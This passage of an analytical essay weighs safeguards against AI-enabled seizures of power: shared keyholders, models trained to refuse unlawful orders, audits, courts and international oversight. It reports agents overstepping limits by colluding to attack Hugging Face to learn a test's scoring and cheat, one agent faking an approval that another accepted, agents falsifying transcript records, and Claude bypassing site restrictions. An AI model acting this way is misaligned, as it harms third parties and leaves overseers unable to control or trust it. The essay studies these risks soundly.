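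OpenAI let three outside researchers study what had happened. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had been communicating without permission and about 700 took part in the attack. One agent became an organiser and gave the others hundreds of jobs. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

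OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Many agents already had answers that would have passed, but they wrongly believed the scoring was stricter, so they kept attacking a real company for no gain in score.

The incident shows that current agents can cooperate on a large scale against their developer's wishes, even when some of them recognise that their actions are out of bounds. It doesn't show that they want power for its own sake. The July attack fits the pattern in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), which found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks. At that point, METR knew of no egregious attempts to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

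The agents were also working without the protections that OpenAI gives its customers. In OpenAI's later tests, its usual instructions and software could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it made these estimates after it knew what to look for. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. One team had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the people who handled an outage in July didn't understand its importance.

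*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes milder cases, in which Claude got around restrictions or submitted a sensitive form on a real website, including on US government sites. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal effects and were much less serious than incidents it had reported earlier. They show that overreach also happens in everyday use, outside hacking tests, but they don't show how common it is and are not evidence of a plan to escape human control.

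*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that the White House told AI firms to secure their systems.

An AI deterrent that exceeds its authority to complete its task may be a more immediate problem than one that seeks power for itself. An AI required to stop every attack could disregard court rulings or national borders that got in its way. If it then broke into a foreign laboratory's computers, that country's government might not believe that it had acted without orders.

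Shutting the system down is also harder when it protects people. After July, OpenAI told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity that triggered them unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is sensible for research, where a pause costs money, but a government that paused its main defence for every serious alarm would give attackers a reason to set off alarms.

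### Several keyholders

Bostrom proposes that several independent bodies approve any use of mass surveillance, and the same requirement could cover the deterrent's other dangerous uses. Requiring approval helps against AI that obeys one person and against exclusive access. It doesn't help against a hidden loyalty, because a model with one might act without waiting for approval.

Requiring more keyholders to agree makes abuse harder, but it also makes the system more likely to be paralyzed in an emergency. Suppose each keyholder independently has a 10% chance of being willing to abuse the system and a 5% chance of being unreachable in a crisis. With one keyholder, the risk of abuse is 10% and the risk of paralysis is 5%. If all of three keyholders must agree, the risk of abuse falls to 0.1%, but the risk of paralysis rises to 14%. If any two of the three are enough, the risks are about 2.8%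 and 0.7%, both lower than with one keyholder.

For the risks to be independent, the keyholders should owe their jobs to different institutions, such as a president, a court and the opposition in parliament. All three would have to know enough about a secret operation to judge it, which would raise the risk of a leak.

Control over American nuclear weapons is only partly shared. Missile crews need at least two officers to launch, but the president alone can give the order. In Richard Nixon's last days in office, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. Schlesinger had no clear legal right to do this, and his instruction depended on human commanders choosing to follow it.

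There doesn't seem to be any legal requirement for a powerful AI system to have several keyholders. In 2026 the United States had something closer to two off switches. In June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on national security grounds. The order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, according to iAfrica's *US government orders Anthropic to shut off access to Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic complied, though it said the government was wrong.

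Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes a dispute in which the two sides gave conflicting accounts and struggled to talk to each other. Officials worried that a company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had been able to use Mythos, which is a serious concern. But the case also shows that a government can switch off a company's best AI within hours, during a quarrel that was partly personal.

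Companies can interrupt the government's work too. Raw Story reports that staff at the US Department of Health and Human Services lost access to Claude with only hours' notice during a legal fight between Anthropic and the administration. Cutting off access could interrupt a coup that depended on a company's servers, but this safeguard wouldn't stop the company and the government from agreeing to misuse a model together.

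### Models that refuse

Developers could train AI to refuse unlawful orders, which would restore some of the protection that soldiers and officials provide. This mainly closes the first route, in which systems obey a leader personally. It could help with the third if the AI also refused unlawful orders from the company's own staff, but anyone able to retrain the model could remove this safeguard.

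Soldiers in many countries already have a duty to disobey clearly criminal orders. The nearest equivalent for AI is company policy. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, the model should not help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. However, the constitution covers Anthropic's mainline models. Some models that the company trains for special purposes don't fully fit it, and a military model might be one of them.

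Governments may not accept the limits AI companies set on how their models are used. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump accused it of trying to force its terms of service on the government. Voters didn't choose Anthropic to decide what their military may do. But if companies drop every limit a president dislikes, their limits won't restrain a president who is planning a coup.

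A model that can refuse may also refuse at the wrong time. It might doubt a lawful order in an emergency, or believe a false story about who the lawful government is. In one worrying episode from the July attack, an agent stopped because it recognised that it had no permission to attack Hugging Face. Another agent then posted an approval with a six-minute deadline, and the first accepted this as authorisation and went ahead. Other agents declined to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Models can refuse, but copies of similar models under similar pressure didn't do so consistently.

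### Audits

The main defence against the second route is to have outside experts check a model for hidden loyalties before anyone gives it power. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three found it. The fourth failed, and it could only talk to the model, without seeing its weights or training data.

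Auditors need deep access, which makes secrecy harder to keep. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data. Each additional person with that access could leak a model that terrorists would want.

An audit is also slow, and its records may be incomplete or false. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record. Searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment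 assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) then describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious.

In all four cases Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was mistakenly connected to the real internet. Testing can itself do damage, as when Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards and with internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

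Most serious audits in 2026 still depend on companies agreeing to them. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. It also admits considering whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators again. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that the law should require investigations after sufficiently severe incidents, as it does after plane crashes. This would make auditors much less dependent on the goodwill of the companies they check. Legal requirements for outside audits are only beginning to appear, and auditors checking for accidents won't necessarily look for a hidden loyalty.

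### Legislatures, courts and other countries

Parliaments and courts can require a warrant before the system watches someone, and they can cut off its funding. These powers mostly address a leader who builds a loyal force in the open, since judges can't rule on a model they don't know exists. Parliaments and courts are also slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that if technology advanced ten times faster while people stayed the same, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A legislature that takes two years to pass a law would then face 20 years' worth of change before the law passed.

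Secret courts save time and protect secrets but get less scrutiny. The American court that approves surveillance for foreign intelligence rejected only 11 of nearly 34,000 requests between 1979 and 2012. Its defenders say officials withdraw or correct weak requests first, but outsiders can't easily check this.

Existing rules are weakest where the deterrent would operate. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Pentagon requires commanders to keep appropriate human judgement over autonomous weapons, but this is its own policy, so a president could have it changed without asking Congress. A law could instead make the deterrent's funding and authority expire every six months unless the legislature renewed them. A would-be dictator might ignore the deadline, but as long as AI had not replaced all the soldiers and officials, those who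 remained would know that the orders were no longer legal.

International oversight could work even after one faction had captured every institution at home. Foreign inspectors might notice a secret model, and a partner country that hosted some of the data centres could switch them off. It would be the hardest safeguard for a coup to defeat, but it would also compromise secrecy the most, because inspectors might learn how to evade the defences. A government that sponsored terrorists could use a seat on the oversight body to delay action against them.

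No international body has those powers over AI. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check nuclear material in many countries, but the scientific panel on AI that the United Nations set up in 2025 can only assess evidence. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping many groups supplied with leading models. This would make exclusive access harder without requiring a new world body, but it would also give terrorists more places to steal a model from.

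Agreements to share power may be possible only if people make them before AI progress speeds up. A government that doesn't know whether it will end up ahead has some reason to accept limits on whoever does. Once it is clearly ahead, accepting those limits would require its leaders to give up power they already hold.
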